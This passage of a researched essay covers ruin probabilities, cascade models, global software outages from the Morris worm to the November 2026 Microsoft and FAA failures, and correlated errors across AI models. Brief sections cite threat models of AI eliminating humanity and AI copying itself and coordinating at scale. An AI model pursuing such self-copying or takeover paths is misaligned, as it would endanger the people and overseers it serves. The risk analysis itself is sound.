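| Yearly chance of ruin | Chance of surviving a century | Time until survival is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 37% | 69 years |
| **1 in 1,000** | 90% | 693 years |
| **1 in 10,000** | 99% | 6,931 years |

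A factory with a 1% chance of a boiler explosion each year has a 37% chance of going a century without one. But after an explosion the owner can buy a better boiler, which may lower the risk in later years.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that anyone who keeps taking a tiny risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. This is true if the risk stays the same, but not necessarily if it shrinks fast enough. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every twenty years, the chance of surviving for ever is about 75%. So a society that cannot avoid a risk of ruin still gains a great deal by reducing it early, although it has to work out how without having seen the failure.

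Taleb and colleagues also treat ruin as an infinite loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Taken literally, this would forbid almost everything, including precautions, since there is a small chance that banning a line of research could prevent a vaccine that humanity turned out to need. They avoid the problem by treating some risks as practically zero, arguing that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. But someone still has to judge which risks are real, and people usually disagree about that.

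This judgement decides how Taleb and colleagues treat their two main examples. They would leave small amounts of nuclear energy to ordinary risk management, because scientists have studied the dangers thoroughly and the worst damage is regional. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, because these can breed with wild plants and farmers grow the same few varieties over enormous areas. These are good reasons to expect modified genes to spread widely, but much weaker reasons to expect ruin, because a gene could reach every continent and do little harm. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues reject this kind of reassurance, because evidence of ruin would come too late to prevent it.

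Their argument about uncertainty is more persuasive. If a climate model is unreliable, the outcome could be worse than it predicts as well as better. Where the worst outcome is irreversible, doubt about the model should make people more careful, though those who distrust it sometimes treat their doubt as a reason to carry on as before.

### How one failure could become a catastrophe

Anyone who believes that a technology could leave nobody able to learn has to explain how. Avin and colleagues divide the explanation into three parts: something damages a critical system, meaning one that people need to survive in anything like their present numbers; a mechanism spreads the damage worldwide; and people fail to prevent or contain it. In their example, an asteroid hits the Earth because nobody has the technology to deflect it, dust spreads around the world, and the loss of sunlight ruins the food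 supply.

Dividing it this way helps planners find measures that work against several dangers. An asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could each darken the sky, so a way to produce food without sunlight would help after any of them. Avin and colleagues agree that the usual methods of disaster response are inadequate where there is no second chance. They still want researchers to study smaller disasters such as Fukushima, which exposed the obvious weakness of having the same authorities promote and supervise Japan's nuclear industry.

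Later research has combined this work with the study of systemic risk. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe how trade, transport and communication networks can amplify a shock, and they add the idea of latent risk, a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. For instance, governments might successfully cool the planet for decades by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. But if a war or an economic collapse stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly during a crisis. They also point out that survivors of a worldwide collapse might be unable to industrialise again, because earlier generations have used up most of the easily reached coal and oil. A catastrophe could therefore end learning by trial and error in practice even if many people survived.

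*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) applies this kind of analysis to AI. It describes how small failures might spread between connected systems and build up until they reach a critical threshold. No single accident would have to be fatal, so people could learn along the way if they recognised the failures as parts of one process.

Some critics deny that humanity could ruin itself. An essay from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, argues that people lack the power to annihilate humanity and are strong enough to recover from their mistakes, but it gives little support for either claim. A companion essay makes the more plausible argument that a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. The survivors could then learn from the disaster, but Arnscheidt and colleagues doubt that they could rebuild.

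Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take the possibility seriously but ask for separate evidence that a failure would start, spread, continue despite attempts to stop it and prevent recovery. They do not estimate probabilities. For illustration, if each step had a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one had happened, the whole chain would have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The figure would be much higher if one event could cause several steps. A long, widespread power cut, for example, could spread the damage, stop the people trying to coordinate a response from communicating and shut down the factories that make spare parts.

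### Wildavsky's defence of error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against the conclusion that people should prevent failures in advance. He compared anticipation, which means preventing harm before it happens, with resilience, which means learning from errors and recovering from them. He thought resilience was usually better because nobody knows in advance which new product will be dangerous. A rule against any trial that might go wrong would stop nearly all trials, including those that would have led to safer medicines and machines. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his ideas, quotes his warning that "without these errors, there is also less new learning".

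Wildavsky also argued that bans can increase danger. Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, summarises his example of a very slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. If a government bans it, manufacturers may switch to a substitute that nobody knows much about. Something like this happened with refrigerants, first when CFCs replaced ammonia and again when HFCs replaced CFCs.

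Wildavsky did allow an exception to trial and error. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Weiner imagined a society so fragile that the slightest error could spread through it and cause a catastrophe. People there would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Taleb and colleagues, in turn, approve of trial and error when mistakes stay small. They praise traditional plant breeding because a harmful variety would die out locally before it spread. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many technologies belong in the exception.

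It is hard to know beforehand whether a trial is small. A CFC refrigerator looked like a modest experiment in 1930, but the trial had become enormous by the time anyone saw the result.

But Wildavsky's objection does expose a weakness in the demand for foresight, because foresight has a mixed record. The physicists of 1946 were right that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, while Molina and Rowland foresaw the loss of ozone but not the hole over Antarctica. Foresight depends on a good theory, and scientists usually build good theories partly by learning from failed experiments.

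### The historical rate of catastrophes

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt counted 17 events that each killed at least 1% of humanity within ten years: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. The rate for events that killed at least 10% of humanity was 0.2% a year, or a 5% chance over 25 years.

No technological accident came close to making the list. Steinhardt concluded that new technology in itself adds little risk, because people have invented a great many things without causing a catastrophe on this scale. This challenges the premise that some technologies could fail beyond recovery, or at least means that anyone who claims this about a particular technology needs to give evidence for it.

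He was more concerned about technologies that resemble the great killers of the past, which were worldwide natural events, organisms that copy themselves and organised groups of people. He thought AI resembled the last two, because it can copy itself and could learn to coordinate in very large groups. He therefore added 10 percentage points to the 5% for the following 25 years. This addition is his personal judgement and does not follow from the counts.

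Historical rates are much less useful for ruin itself. No list of past disasters can include an event that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom named this problem the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Extending the trend from smaller disasters is also unsafe. In Steinhardt's data, a catastrophe ten times as deadly is about a tenth as frequent, which would imply that an event killing all of humanity happens once every 5,000 years. Our species has lasted about 300,000 years, so the trend must break down somewhere between events that kill a tenth of humanity and events that kill everyone. Old records also cover conditions that no longer apply. Before 1500, almost nothing that people did in Europe could harm anyone in the Americas, and nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years.

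### When more people can cause a disaster

A historical average will also be too low if the danger is growing. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, modelled a world in which dangerous technology keeps getting cheaper. If n groups each have a yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × T)

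If 100 groups each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a global accident, the chance of one in a century is about 10%. But cheaper equipment lets more groups take part. The table compares a constant number of groups with a number that doubles every two years.

| Chance that a catastrophe has happened | 100 groups throughout | 100 groups at first, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
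| **10%** | after 105 years | after 11 years |
| **50%** | after 693 years | after 16 years |
| **95%** | after 3,000 years | after 21 years |

With growth like this, the chance rises from modest to overwhelming in about ten years, a period Shovelain and Turchin call a "dangerous decade". Even if every group became ten times as careful, the dates in the last column would come less than seven years later.

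The model is more useful for showing the effect of growth than for forecasting. By its twenty-first year, well over 100,000 groups could cause a global catastrophe, assuming governments had done nothing to stop them. Shovelain and Turchin themselves propose a worldwide system that would license only a limited number of groups to use dangerous technology.

Shovelain and Turchin also raise an objection to the idea that the first failure would be the last. A smaller catastrophe might halt the technology before a larger one became possible. They cite Willard Wells's estimate that smaller catastrophes are two or three times as likely as larger ones. If both kinds happen at random at constant rates, the larger one would still come first between a quarter and a third of the time. Even the smaller catastrophe would be terrible, since they mean one that stops technological progress for a considerable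 time without killing everyone. And if the number of dangerous groups grew very quickly, several such disasters could happen together and amount to a global catastrophe.

People can also learn from near misses, which do far less harm than accidents. After test data set off the nuclear alarm of 1979, the American military built a separate site for such tests. Nobody had to die for people to correct a fault that might have helped start a war. This weakens the premise that safety comes mainly from failures, because a near miss can teach much of the same lesson. But somebody has to notice the near miss, understand it and tell the people who run similar systems, which did not happen before Chernobyl.

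Some failures give no such warning. A cracked boiler may leak before it bursts, and an epidemic begins with a few cases, but a shared fault may cause no trouble until every copy fails. People then find the fault in time only if they look for it, as programmers did before 2000. If the failure could also destroy the means of recovery, none of these objections refutes the case for foresight.

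## Software failures that spread across the world, 1988 to 2026

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, used a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to release a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next over a network. It got in through flaws in common Unix software, including an email program, and by guessing passwords. By the next morning, it had severely slowed computers at universities, laboratories and military sites across the United States.

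The worm deleted no files. The court that upheld Morris's conviction found that he had wanted to demonstrate the weak security of computer networks, while a more popular account is that he wanted to measure the size of the internet. Either aim required the worm to go unnoticed, so Morris tried to stop copies from piling up. Each new copy checked whether another was already running on the machine, and usually quit if it found one. But an administrator could have blocked the worm by making a machine always report a running copy, so Morris had the worm ignore that report one time in seven.

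He badly underestimated how often the copies would check a machine for an existing copy. A machine that received 70 visits ended up with about ten extra copies, each of which sent out visits of its own. The rule cut the growth rate of the number of copies to about a seventh of what it would have been otherwise, but the growth was still exponential, and the copies soon used up the machines' processing power.

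Journalists reported that the worm had infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later wrote that he was there when someone came up with this figure by guessing that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm might have reached 10% of them. The astronomer Clifford Stoll surveyed the network and found that the worm had infected about 2,000 machines within fifteen hours. Most sites recovered in a few days. Another friend of Morris had sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

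Morris released the worm deliberately but did not intend its worst effects. These stayed mostly inside the United States because most of the internet was there. By January 2003 the internet was global. That month, a worm called Slammer infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines worldwide within about ten minutes.

### How cascades grow

A worm copies itself, but failures can also spread between machines that merely depend on each other. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. The first failure then leads to R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

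1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The average accident involves 2 failures for R = 0.5, 10 for R = 0.9 and 100 for R = 0.99. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the chain can run through the whole system, although it may still stop early by chance. A company that saves money by removing spare capacity might raise R from 0.9 to 0.99. Each failure would then cause only 10% more failures than before, but the average accident would be ten times as large.

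Accidents also vary widely around this average. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent rare events usually do, then at R = 0.9 about 41% of chains end with the first failure, and a few long ones pull the average up to 10. At exactly R = 1, the chance that a chain exceeds n failures is roughly 0.8/√n when n is large, so about 8% of chains would exceed 100 failures and 0.8% would exceed 10,000. This is a heavy tail with an α of 0.5, close to the 0.4 estimated for the cost of nuclear accidents. Very large accidents can therefore have the same kind of cause as small ones.

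The formula treats every failure as equally dangerous to its neighbours, but a real system may withstand one failed neighbour and not three. In *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts gave each node in a network a threshold, the share of its neighbours that must fail before it fails too. For example, with a threshold of 18%, a node with five neighbours fails when one of them does, because one is 20% of five. A node with ten neighbours fails once two of them have failed.

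Watts found that a single failure could bring down a large part of such a network only if the nodes that one failed neighbour could topple formed a large enough connected cluster. At a threshold of 18%, this happened when nodes had between about one and six neighbours on average. With fewer connections, the network was too fragmented for a failure to spread far. With more, most nodes had enough healthy neighbours to withstand a single failure.

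Just below the upper limit, nearly every failure died out at once, but very occasionally one spread to almost the whole network. That failure differed from the others only in where it began. An engineer who had watched the network absorb a thousand failures would have good reason to call it stable, but the next failure could still spread to almost all of it.

The model leaves out repairs and people who step in, so it exaggerates how far many real cascades would go. Extra connections protect well-connected nodes in the model, but they can be a danger in computer systems because when one machine fails, the others often have to take over its work.

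### The Flash Crash and NotPetya

On 6 May 2010 the main American share index fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the fall to an investment fund that was selling futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The fund's computer program tried to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to each other within seconds, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

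The exchange's computers then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, as they were designed to do when prices moved too far. Buyers returned and the price began to rise. Meanwhile, the panic had spread to individual shares, some of which sold for one cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The exchange's owner disagreed with the regulators' account, denying that the fund had caused the crash, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader whose fake orders had added to the pressure. But it is hard to dispute that the five-second pause interrupted a cascade too fast for any person to follow.

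On 27 June 2017, attackers sent a destructive worm called NotPetya to Ukrainian businesses in an update to a popular tax program. The American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. On each machine, the worm collected passwords from memory and tried them on other computers. It also used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. The stolen passwords worked even on patched machines, so one unpatched computer could expose a whole company.

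Many multinational companies had offices in Ukraine, and their private networks carried the worm to the rest of the world. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and put its loss at up to $300 million. The drug company Merck lost several times as much. A White House official estimated the total damage at $10 billion. The worm also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, which suggests the attackers had little control over where it went. It spread mainly inside private networks and didn't search the open internet for victims, so most companies with no link to an infected network escaped.

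NotPetya was an attack, not an accident, but it shows how far damage can spread beyond the intended target. Both NotPetya and the Flash Crash were cascades, but the largest computer failure of the following decade did not spread from one machine to another.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a single error can crash the whole computer. Several times a day, CrowdStrike sent Falcon small files that described new kinds of suspicious behaviour.

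Early in 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 input fields, but the code that fed information to the rules supplied only 20. This did no harm for months, because every rule accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon never read it. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that did need the 21st value. Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, into memory it was not supposed to use, and Windows crashed. A program that checked new files had approved this one because it was written to expect 21 inputs.

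CrowdStrike sent the file to customers all over the world at the same time, at 04:09 UTC. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Microsoft estimated that these were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but their failure had large effects because so many belonged to airlines, banks, broadcasters and hospitals. China was largely unaffected because few organisations there used CrowdStrike.

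Parametrix, which analyses cloud risks for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20% of that. A commonly quoted worldwide figure is $10 billion, though such totals depend heavily on the assumed cost of an hour of lost work. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million.

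Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Machines with encrypted disks also needed a 48-digit recovery key, which some companies kept on servers that had crashed as well. At 15 minutes per machine, the repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a thousand years of full-time work for one person. Thousands of technicians worked at once, and about 99% of the usual number of machines were running again by 29 July.

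CrowdStrike had let customers delay new versions of Falcon itself, but it sent the small rule files to everyone immediately. After the accident, it began releasing these files in stages too, starting with a small group and expanding only if nothing went wrong. It also let customers choose when to receive them. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines, the same file would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

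A first group can catch only the faults that appear in it. If a fault appears on a fraction q of machines, the chance that it appears on none of a group of n machines is (1 − q)^n. The CrowdStrike fault crashed practically every machine that loaded the file, so even a handful of machines would have exposed it. A fault that affects 1 machine in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing unnoticed through a group of 1,000, but less than a 1% chance with a group of 50,000. Staging also has a drawback for a security company, because customers in the later groups wait longer for protection against a new attack.

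### The cloud outages of late 2025

Companies that rent computing power from the same few suppliers can all lose it at once, even if they install nothing. On 20 October 2025 two automated processes at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud supplier, interfered with each other and erased the network address of an important database service in Virginia. Other Amazon services depended on that database, and customers far from Virginia used those services. The disruption lasted about 15 hours and affected banks, games, messaging apps and government websites in dozens of countries. Nine days later a faulty configuration change at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, caused another outage of several hours.

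Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, had two failures soon afterwards. On 18 November, a change to a database doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare copied to all its machines every few minutes. The larger file exceeded a limit in the software and crashed it. Engineers at first suspected an attack. On 5 December, Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in a popular web programming tool when one of its changes broke part of the network. About 28% of its web traffic failed for 25 minutes. Cloudflare normally released software in stages, but it made this change through a system that updated the whole network within seconds. A year later, people would suspect that a rushed repair had caused another outage.

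### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed on 12 November 2026. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*), although some customers got their email back several hours before it ended.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the version of Windows on its gateway servers, which direct traffic to the email service. The defect took effect only under heavy load. That day, planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, traffic from the meeting program Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considered this combination normal, and the servers would have handled it without the defect. The outage fits Perrow's idea of a normal accident better than Y2K did, because several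 conditions that were harmless alone combined in a way nobody had foreseen. Because the servers shared the defect, a combination that stopped one could also stop the rest.

Microsoft had introduced the defect in a July update. The update passed its load tests, but testers had mostly used weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer ones with more processor cores, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). A staged release would probably have missed it too, because the update caused no trouble for about four months.

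When a server stopped responding, the system automatically sent its traffic to the next healthy one. If a fraction f of identical servers fails and the total traffic stays the same, each remaining server must carry

1 / (1 − f)

times its normal load. Almost 14% of the servers were already out of service, which meant about 16% more work for the others. At the worst point more than 80% were unresponsive, and by this formula the rest would have faced over five times their normal load. Each failure therefore made the next one more likely, so R rose as the cascade went on. It also explains why restarting servers failed, since the waiting traffic overwhelmed each one as soon as it came back. Engineers couldn't simply reverse a change that was months old, and spent about 15 hours writing and installing a new update.

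*Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (Kehoe, 2026) describes an outage that drew more than 7.7 million complaints in 60 hours on Downdetector, a website that collects reports of faults. More than 90 countries and territories each had at least 1,000 complaints. Some British hospitals rescheduled procedures, Japan's Digital Agency could not receive email, and New Zealand's immigration service paused visa processing. The outage lasted long enough for workers in one region after another to discover it when they started their day. But the internet connections that Kehoe's company measures kept their normal speed, because the failure spread only within Microsoft's own platform.

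### Air traffic control, banks and Apple

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 American centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

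The trouble came from a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router, a device that directs network traffic. About 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds overloaded older equipment elsewhere. *FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026) reports that the attempts affected backup lines as well as the main ones. As with the two pumps behind the same closed valves, the backup gave little protection because the same cause reached both lines.

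The companies disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper wire to fibre. HPE, which owns the maker of the new device, replied that the device had worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it, as Burke (2026) reports in *‘Incompatibility Between Two Different Network Routers’ Caused FAA Air Ground-Stop Network Shutdown*. The FAA switched off the flood-causing function on more than 60 other routers from the same maker. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told Congress that his department needed to watch its contractors more closely, according to Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026).

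On Monday 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions, which also affected customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and the payment service Zelle (Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). Chase said that customers could still reach their accounts and money (quoted in Xinhua (2026), *Service outages reported at major U.S. banks*), but many people complained that they could not. On Tuesday Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store had problems after what Apple called a faulty internal update. The internal network of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, failed the same day. *Global tech outages expose need for stronger digital risk safeguards* (Business Standard, 2026) quotes an official explanation that this happened during routine maintenance.

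### Were the November outages connected?

So many failures in six days made people suspect an attack, and then AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, cybersecurity specialist Adam Segal concluded that all the public evidence pointed to separate technical causes. No affected organisation blamed hackers, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, ruled out a cyberattack. Some suspected an AI tool for planning air traffic, which the FAA had expanded a few days earlier. Duffy denied that the tool was connected to the main radar and tracking systems.

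A more plausible theory is that AI contributed to the outages indirectly. In the preceding months, AI models had found thousands of flaws in widely used software, including the programming languages PHP and Java. Attackers could use the same models to find and exploit them, so companies were under pressure to repair the flaws quickly, and a rushed repair can break something else. Senator Mark Warner held this view. Clayton also linked the outages to companies installing repairs on a much larger scale than before, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

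The theory describes a real danger, as Cloudflare's failure in December 2025 showed, but the causes that the organisations gave support it only weakly:

| Outage | Stated cause | Fit with hurried repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | Defect from July, exposed by heavy load | Poor, unless the July update was itself rushed |
| **Air traffic control** | New router and older equipment | Poor, since this was a planned upgrade |
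| **JPMorgan Chase** | Internal software bug | Unclear |
| **Apple** | Faulty internal update | Possible, if the update repaired a security flaw |

Several engineers were also sceptical. Liz Fong-Jones, of the software company Honeycomb, said in an interview for Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026) that the incidents had very little in common and that cascading failures had been happening for decades. The security technologist Bruce Schneier thought people were mistaking a coincidence for a conspiracy. David Woods, who studies the safety of complex systems, emphasised management more, telling Walker that organisations were cutting out tests and cross-checks to work faster and more cheaply. If Woods is right, outages with no technical connection could share a cause, and AI could add to the pressure to cut checks even if it wrote none of the faulty code.

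Downdetector's figures only partly support the impression that everything was breaking. Gioino (2026) reports in *The whole internet screams at once* that the site received 6.4 million American reports in the seven days to 17 November, about four times as many as in a typical week. An earlier count of nearly 6 million, for the week ending a day before, was already the highest weekly total in a year. But the number of large outages over 30 days was ordinary, because October had been quiet. The earlier count, which missed Apple, found three, compared with a typical five.

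These two results are compatible because reports measure how many people notice a failure, and Microsoft alone accounted for about 60% of the American total. Downdetector counted four large outages in the November week, which is less remarkable. If large outages happen independently at a rate of five every 30 days, about 3% of weeks, or one or two a year, will have four or more by chance. Two other weeks in the previous twelve months had more than four. Downdetector also found that large outages had become rarer since about 2022. This is evidence against the idea that software was already failing more often, though Downdetector's data don't show what causes an outage, and a few months of hurried repairs might not yet affect a trend over several years.

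### Recovery in hours or days

Failures at Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the cloud suppliers each stopped work on several continents, but most customers were working again within hours or days. A town can't recover from a chemical leak that quickly, and the ozone layer needs decades. Software recovers faster because a fault usually leaves the machine undamaged, and engineers can copy a correct version as easily as the faulty one. In these cases, the engineers also knew what a working system looked like, because it had been working the day before.

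Severity was also limited because people could safely stop what they were doing. The FAA grounded flights "out of an abundance of caution" (FAA, *Nationwide Ground Stop*), which avoided a risk of collisions but disrupted thousands of journeys. Banks can process a delayed payment the next day, but hospitals cannot always wait that long. After the CrowdStrike failure, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could check. Some of the affected services held patient records or scans, or monitored patients. The researchers did not measure whether any patients came to harm, and CrowdStrike disputed their method.

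Recovery also depends on whether engineers need the failed system to repair it. In October 2021, a maintenance mistake disconnected Facebook from the internet for about six hours. The same mistake disabled the tools its engineers would have used to correct it, so they had to go to the data centres and get through security there.

NotPetya came closer to causing a permanent loss because it destroyed data. Maersk kept about 150 synchronised copies of the directory that controlled access to its network, so that the others could replace any copy that failed. The worm wiped every copy it could reach. Technicians found one intact in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the computer offline before the worm arrived.

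## AI models that fail in the same way at once, 2021 to 2026

When CrowdStrike's update failed, the affected computers crashed and their owners knew immediately. But a faulty AI model usually keeps running, and gives the same wrong answer or the same kind of bad advice to everyone who asks something similar. The models most people use are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Companies build other products on these models, from customer-service chatbots to tools that sort job applications, so one fault can appear in seemingly unrelated products.

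### How many people rely on how few models

According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026), at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week. More than a billion people now use AI, though not all of them weekly. In some countries over half the population uses it, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Even so, a fault in a leading model could affect people on several continents on the day it appeared.

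Few companies can supply such a model. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), estimated that developing one costs up to hundreds of millions of dollars, and added that companies with many users can train their next model on the data those users generate. About 65% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24% from China. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that a small number of similar models will power many of the world's AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

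It is harder to say how many products rely on each model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) refers to hundreds of applications built on a single model. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers and regulators struggle to track everything people use a given model for, which also makes it hard to test the model fully before release.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliance on a few models creates single points of failure, where one fault can spread to every application that depends on the model. The works they cite support this as a possibility. One is a philosophical paper by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman about people whom the same algorithm rejects everywhere, and another is a mathematical model of hiring. In a third, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues ran experiments and found that systems trained on the same data tended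 to fail the same people, but their results for systems built on the same model were mixed. None of these three works describes a fault that did serious harm across several industries. Bengio and colleagues also noted in the 2025 edition that there was little research on predicting such failures.

Hacker and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. One widely used model may fail everywhere, or several models may fail together because their developers used similar data or designs. Buying from different suppliers protects against the first kind but does little about the second.

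### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

A monoculture is a field or region planted with a single crop. The usual worry is that one disease could destroy all of it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that an algorithm used by everyone can do harm even without such a shock.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can use its own recruiter or buy a ranking from the same vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it would give both firms the same ranking, while the recruiters make their mistakes independently. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available.

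Suppose, to simplify, that one applicant is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. A recruiter has a 50% chance of ranking her first, and the algorithm has a 70% chance. Each ranks her last otherwise.

| | Chance that each firm hires her | Chance that one of them does |
|---|---|---|
| **Both use recruiters** | 37.5% | 75% |
| **Only one uses the algorithm** | 52.5% for that firm, 32.5% for the other | 85% |
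| **Both use the algorithm** | 35% | 70% |

A firm is more likely to hire a strong candidate if it uses the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. But if both firms use it, each is less likely to hire her than if neither did, because when the algorithm misses her, both firms miss her.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under two fairly mild conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either is still better on average than the second choice. Second, a firm choosing second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. When both conditions hold, there is some algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters and rational for each firm to adopt, but that lowers the average quality of the people hired. An algorithm that is far more accurate than the recruiters still raises the average quality.

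Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, worked out how large the loss can be for any number of firms and any number of sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while the 2021 paper was by Jon Kleinberg.) They compared the best possible arrangement with any stable one, meaning one in which no firm could gain by changing its source. The people hired in a stable arrangement are worth, in total, at least half as much as those hired in the best one.

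The proof starts with the people whom each firm would hire in the best arrangement. If other firms have already hired people worth at least half the total, the result follows. If not, firms could have hired people worth more than half the total by switching to a different source. No firm can gain by switching, so the firms must already be hiring people worth at least that much. In the example above, the loss is much smaller than half, because the best arrangement finds the outstanding applicant 85% of the time and the stable arrangement does so 70% of the time.

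This is reassuring about ordinary conditions, although losing half the value would still be a large loss. But the guarantee assumes that every source is more likely to rank two applicants correctly than incorrectly, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that without this assumption the loss has no limit. A systematic fault in the algorithm everyone uses could violate the assumption, so the guarantee is weakest for the kind of failure that matters most here.

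### How often different models make the same mistake

Firms could avoid some of this by using different models, provided those models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

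| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HELM** | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| **Hugging Face** | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect. On HELM, pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often when both were wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

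These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Random guessing is a low standard of comparison because question writers include tempting wrong answers, and two strangers would often choose the same one. The answer key can also be wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in the collection behind HELM's test contained an error. If two models both give the right answer to a question with a faulty key, that counts as a shared mistake, which would happen more often with accurate models.

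But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test with no answer key. Twenty models rated how well applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from the human ratings, since an odd judgement by the researchers would look like an error by every model. Using a different measure, Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

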